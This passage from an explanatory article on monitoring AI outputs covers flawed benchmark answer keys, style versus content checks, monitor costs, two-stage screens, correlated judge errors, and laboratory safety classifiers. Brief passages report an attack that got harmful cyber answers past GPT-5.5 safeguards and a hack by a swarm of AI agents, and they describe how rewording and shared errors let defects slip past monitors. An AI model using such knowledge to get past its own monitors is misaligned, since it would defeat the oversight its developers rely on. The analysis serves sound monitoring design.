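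The researchers considered using an LLM judge, because the same formula can be written in many equivalent ways, but decided that it would add another source of error. Instead, they gave values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number, which a program can compare with the expert's. The expert's answer still has to be right, and the question has to be clear. After the final runs, the researchers found two questions that hadn't fully specified their conventions, and they adjusted the marking to allow for the different readings.

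OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score at first seemed to be nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). When the researchers showed Astra the expert answers it had failed to match, it responded that the experts were wrong. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) reports that several of the physicists then rechecked their work and found small errors.

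Older physics tests had worse problems. Experts re-graded six of them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026). According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), only 12 of 250 answers marked wrong were physics errors by the model. The rest were marked wrong because of problems such as incorrect reference answers, ambiguous questions and faulty grading.

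This is what we should expect as models improve. Suppose that a model gets a share $m$ of problems wrong, that the answer key is wrong on a share $k$, and that a monitor flags every mismatch. If the errors are independent and the two never make the same mistake, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{m}{m + k - mk}.$$

If the answer key is wrong on 5% of problems and the model is wrong on 30%, about 90% of the monitor's flags are right. If the model is wrong on only 2%, 29% of the flags are right. Most flags then point to mistakes in the key, even though the monitor works exactly as before.

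A mismatch is still useful if the monitor treats it as a reason to redo the calculation rather than as a verdict. Ideally, a person or program that has seen neither answer would redo it. It also helps to recheck some matching answers, because mismatches reveal only the mistakes that the model and the expert don't share. A test that rechecks only mismatches will tend to overstate the model's accuracy.

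A matching number also doesn't show that the derivation was sound, as the earlier experiment with monitors of physics solutions demonstrated. Whether the derivation was sound may not matter for a calculation that someone needs once, but it matters more if other researchers want to reuse the method on a new problem.

### When nobody has the answer

Some outputs, such as decisions about which research to fund, can't be checked against an expert's answer because experts have only opinions about them. A proposal may contain no false statements and still lead to a year of wasted work.

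*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers had a strong opinion about which was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, while other human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

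Even that 60% is shaky. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 92 pairs would usually score somewhere between 40% and 60%.

The human agreement figure is also presumably higher than it would be on an ordinary set of proposals, because the benchmark left out pairs on which the researchers had weak opinions.

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-5.5 and 50 people with relevant expertise compared pairs of research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

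This doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 was a better judge than the experts. When five experts split four to one, a judge that sides with the majority agrees with four of them, while the dissenter agrees with none of the others and lowers the experts' average agreement. The published figures imply that a judge that sided with the majority on every pair would have matched 72% to 78% of the individual verdicts. GPT-5.5's 68% is therefore close to the most any judge could have reached, and shows that its opinions were fairly typical. With only ten pairs, the margin of error runs from 54% to 80%.

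The reports described experiments that an automated system had already run, so a judge could consider whether the results supported the claims, whereas a proposal has no results yet. That difference may explain much of the gap between 68% and 60% in the two studies, although the experts, the judges and the selection of pairs also differed.

### Why style is most tempting here

A monitor that judged the Jacobian counterexample by its presentation could be proved wrong within minutes. But if a monitor prefers polished proposals, its developers may never discover its mistakes and learn from them, because nobody runs the proposals it rejects.

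When there is no right answer to check against, monitors are usually scored on their agreement with experts, but this doesn't solve the problem. If the experts also prefer confident writing, a monitor can score well by rewarding it, and the score will look like evidence of good judgement. The benchmark of 600 restyled ideas showed that LLM judges do respond to the wording of scientific ideas. Both studies limited this effect by using the same system to write all the proposals or reports, so differences in polish were probably small. A real funder would receive proposals from many people and models, and some would be much better written than others.

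The two-way test from the start still works without a right answer. A developer can reword a proposal to see whether the verdict stays the same, then remove its control group or make its sample too small and see whether the verdict changes. This shows whether the monitor detects when a proposal gets worse, but not whether it can pick the best one.

Sometimes the best option is to run the research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Designing experiments for a given problem is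 a different skill from choosing between proposals, so this doesn't contradict the poor scores on TASTE. But the measure depends on what the experiments achieved, so a plan gets no credit for elegance if it fails.

If AI makes small experiments cheap, a funder could pilot each promising proposal and compare the results, which a monitor could check. That won't work for every proposal. Baig and colleagues point out that AI safety research often involves forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and no experiment today can settle such a forecast. A monitor can still check the facts, citations and calculations in such a proposal, but people will have to decide whether the research is worth doing.

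## When is a style check worth running beside a content check?

A style check is worth running when the rule it enforces is about style. It can also help when a developer can't check the content of every output, as long as the developer uses it only to choose which outputs to check first. If the developer uses it to exclude outputs from the content check, defects in well-written outputs will go undetected.

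### Rules that are about style

A company might want its support agent to answer in the customer's language, avoid an abusive tone and give a source for every figure. A program can check all of this in a fraction of a second without looking up any evidence. It also isn't a problem if the model rewords an output to pass, because a model that drops the insults to get past a tone check has followed the rule.

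Style checks are easy to mistake for broader ones. A program can spot a paragraph with no citation, but a content check is needed to find out whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim. A tone check may also pass a politely worded threat.

Style is also good evidence of who wrote something, as the 2019 tests on machine-written news showed. This helps a journal that bans AI-written reviews, though style doesn't show whether a review is good.

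Information about style can also help a content judge. For example, a small module helped LLM judges by describing the styling of research ideas to them.

### What each check costs

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a small commercial model that picks from a list of permitted answers and writes no text. Jev gave 5,003 verdicts on about 1,060 outputs for $0.063. It was significantly more accurate than an LLM judge in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another 4.

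When the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, each verdict cost between 0.04 and 0.4 cents. VeriScore, the fact-checking pipeline described earlier, checked 34 claims per response in one test. At the same price per claim, fact-checking a response would cost roughly 1 to 14 cents, plus the cost of splitting it into claims, searching and reading the results.

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
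|---|---|
| Jev, about five criteria per output | $0.06 |
| LLM judge from a cheaper tier, same criteria | $0.95 to $10.80 |
| Search-based fact-checker, 34 claims per output (estimate) | $12 to $140, plus searches |
| People checking short biographies (2023) | $4,000 |

An entailment model is small, but it may have to compare every claim with every sentence of the source. Checking 10 claims against 30 sentences this way requires 300 comparisons. The cost of running the model depends on the developer's hardware and on how many comparisons a search can rule out.

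Simple classifiers can run on an ordinary processor. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that settles clear cases with such a classifier and sends uncertain ones to a slower stage. Treating more cases as uncertain raised the delay from 59 to 75 milliseconds for toxic language, and hardly changed accuracy for hate speech and personal data.

The other extreme is long records of what AI agents did. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI analyse the material, or about $300 per transcript if we ignore the message board.

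Differences this large are a good reason to run a cheap check before an expensive one, but the cheap check can be a content check too. Developers write their own question for Jev, so it could check for medical claims or drug doses instead of polished prose, for a few cents per 1,000 outputs.

### A screen in front of the content check

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective, and a content check has 90% recall and 90% specificity. Run on everything, the check finds 90 defects and raises 990 false alarms. Now suppose a style screen runs first and forwards only 60 of the defective outputs and 1,000 of the sound ones to the content check. The third row of the table shows the results if rewording reduces the number of defective outputs the screen forwards to 10.

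| | Outputs checked for content | Defects found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content check on everything | 10,000 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Style screen first | 1,060 | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| Style screen first, after rewording | 1,010 | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The screen cuts the number of content checks by 89% and makes each flag four times as likely to be right, which matters because false alarms otherwise swamp the real defects when defects are rare. But it also costs 36 of the 90 defects that the content check would have found. With $r_s$ as the screen's recall and $r_c$ as the content check's recall on what the screen passes on, the recall of the whole system is

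$$r = r_s \times r_c = 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54.$$

Even a perfect content check couldn't raise this above 0.6.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on the budget. Suppose a content check costs 10 cents and a style check a tenth of a cent. Checking everything costs $1,000, while the two-stage system costs $116. A developer with only $116 could instead run the content check on 1,160 outputs picked at random, but that would find about 10 defects, while the two-stage system finds 54.

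After rewording, the screen is slightly worse than random sampling. The 1,010 outputs it passes on contain 10 defects, which is just under the 1% share in the whole collection. The screen no longer helps find defects, but the developer sees it pass on about as many outputs as before.

The example's figure of 60 defects is also generous. Most of the hallucination detectors tested earlier did little better than chance on realistic data, and a screen that picks at random would pass on about 10 defects. Before relying on a style screen, a developer needs to measure its recall on outputs from their own system.

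### Ordering the queue instead

The same style score can set the order in which the content check reviews outputs. If the check eventually reviews every output, a misleading score only delays the review of a defective one, and recall stays at 90%. This suits outputs that can wait, such as reports due at the end of the week.

If the money runs out partway through the queue, the content check never reaches the outputs at the bottom, so the style score determines which outputs get checked at all. Checking a random sample from the bottom shows what the style score is missing. In the example, the developer could check the 1,060 most suspicious outputs and then 500 chosen at random from the other 8,940. While the style screen works, those 8,940 contain 40 defects, and the content check should find about 2 in the sample. After rewording, they contain 90, and it should find about 4 or 5.

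A single batch is too small to separate the two counts reliably. Over ten batches, the totals would be about 20 and 45, a large enough difference to give a clear warning. The sample would also produce about 50 false alarms per batch, so someone has to confirm the flags before counting them. Sampling raises the share of outputs checked from 11% to 16%, and it is the only part of the arrangement that can reveal that the style score has stopped working.

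### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the content check is as accurate on the outputs the screen passes on as it is on outputs in general. This may not hold if the two monitors respond to the same things. If all 990 sound outputs that the content check wrongly flags are among the 1,000 sound outputs that the screen passes on, the screen removes no false alarms.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for security testing, makes the same point with a scanner that catches 90% of real problems and has a false alarm rate of 30%. If 5% of cases are real problems, only 14% of its flags are correct. Adding a judge with 85% recall and a 10% false alarm rate raises that to 57%, although combined recall falls from 90% to about 77%. The improvement depends on the scanner and judge making independent errors, and *Agentic Security* warns that two differently prompted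 models from one family tend to fail on the same inputs.

When a flag from either monitor is enough, adding a second monitor helps less if it misses the same defects as the first. Two monitors with 80% recall would together miss only 4% of defects if their misses were independent, but 20% if they missed the same ones.

For a panel of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry about as much information:

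$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among the ten LLM judges in its main panel, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them worth about 2.2. Adding judges can't push the effective number above $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation, so at 0.39 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three.

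All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it seems.

Choosing better models or different suppliers only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among their most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

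### A different design with the same errors

Jev seemed a promising partner for LLM judges because it works so differently from them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on seven sets of texts that people had rated on graded scales: four of chatbot dialogues and one each of essays by language learners, replies from AI assistants, and long answers to questions. From each set they took the 12 wrong verdicts in which Jev was most confident, 84 in all.

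Three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek then gave 252 verdicts on the same items. Rao and Callison-Burch report that 242 of these, or 96%, repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. All three judges must have repeated it on at least 74 of the 84 items. A similar model from Perplexity did somewhat better, as the LLM judges repeated 87% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

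Some of these errors may be defensible. Six of the sets had several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors in those sets. Most of the judges also gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. These were ratings of quality, so the result may not apply to checking claims against evidence.

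As a cheap first stage, Jev added little accuracy but often cut costs. Using its confident verdicts and sending the other cases to an LLM judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. On seven of the nine sets in the full study, a combination that matched the best LLM judge cost less than half as much.

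A style check would probably add little to an LLM judge, because many LLM judges already favour polished text and would tend to make the same errors. Its errors should overlap less with those of a solver or a database lookup, whose results don't depend on tone. But even a coin flip would err independently of the other monitor, so the style check must also be better than chance at finding the defects that monitor misses.

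A developer can measure the overlap by running both monitors on a small set of outputs with trusted labels, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a method that needs no labels and counts the contradictions that monitors share. If two monitors both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share at least one error. The count is only a minimum of their shared errors, because monitors can share a false belief without contradicting themselves.

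### What the laboratories run

AI companies already run low-compute classifiers ahead of slower models, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons or hacking. These monitors look for dangerous content rather than false claims, but the same arithmetic applies.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier monitor that covers all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier decides whether text is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the text falls into a dangerous category and can block it.

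| Tier | Recall | Share of flags that are right | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Text resembling real traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult cases |

If the errors were independent, the two tiers together would catch about 80% of the dangerous text. That figure is probably too low for ordinary traffic, because the second tier's test included attacks that had gotten past an earlier version.

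The card doesn't give false alarm rates, but the topic classifier's rate follows from its other figures and the share of traffic that is about biology. With recall $r$, a share $p$ of right flags and a share $\pi$ of biology text, the false alarm rate is

$$f = r \cdot \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The false-alarm rate was about 1.8% if 5% of the test traffic was about biology, and about 0.3% if 1% was. Either way, a false alarm at this stage does little harm because it only sends the text to the reasoning model, so OpenAI was able to set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology text.

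Topic is a better basis for a gate than style. Someone who wants instructions for growing a virus can ask for them in any tone, but the answer will still be about biology.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Anthropic, in which the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and sent roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the combined system takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, so the system needed a first stage that used less compute, since sending less traffic to the second would save little more.

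Anthropic therefore replaced the first classifier with a probe of the model's hidden states. The final system used an eighth as much compute as the two-stage version without probes. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the company's earlier system. So at most 5 in 10,000 exchanges were false alarms, compared with 990 in 10,000 for the content check in the example above. The flag rate doesn't measure what share of harmful exchanges the system caught.

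The second stage of this system combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two appeared to detect different signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites related work in which a probe followed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

OpenAI has since extended its approach. Its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes a cybersecurity topic classifier followed by a reasoning model, but its safeguards section gives no recall or false alarm rate for either. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find an attack that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked because of a configuration problem. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added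 classifiers that read the model's hidden states.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer chain that the company uses to monitor its own internal agents. The chain starts with probes, then moves to a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the chain on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.
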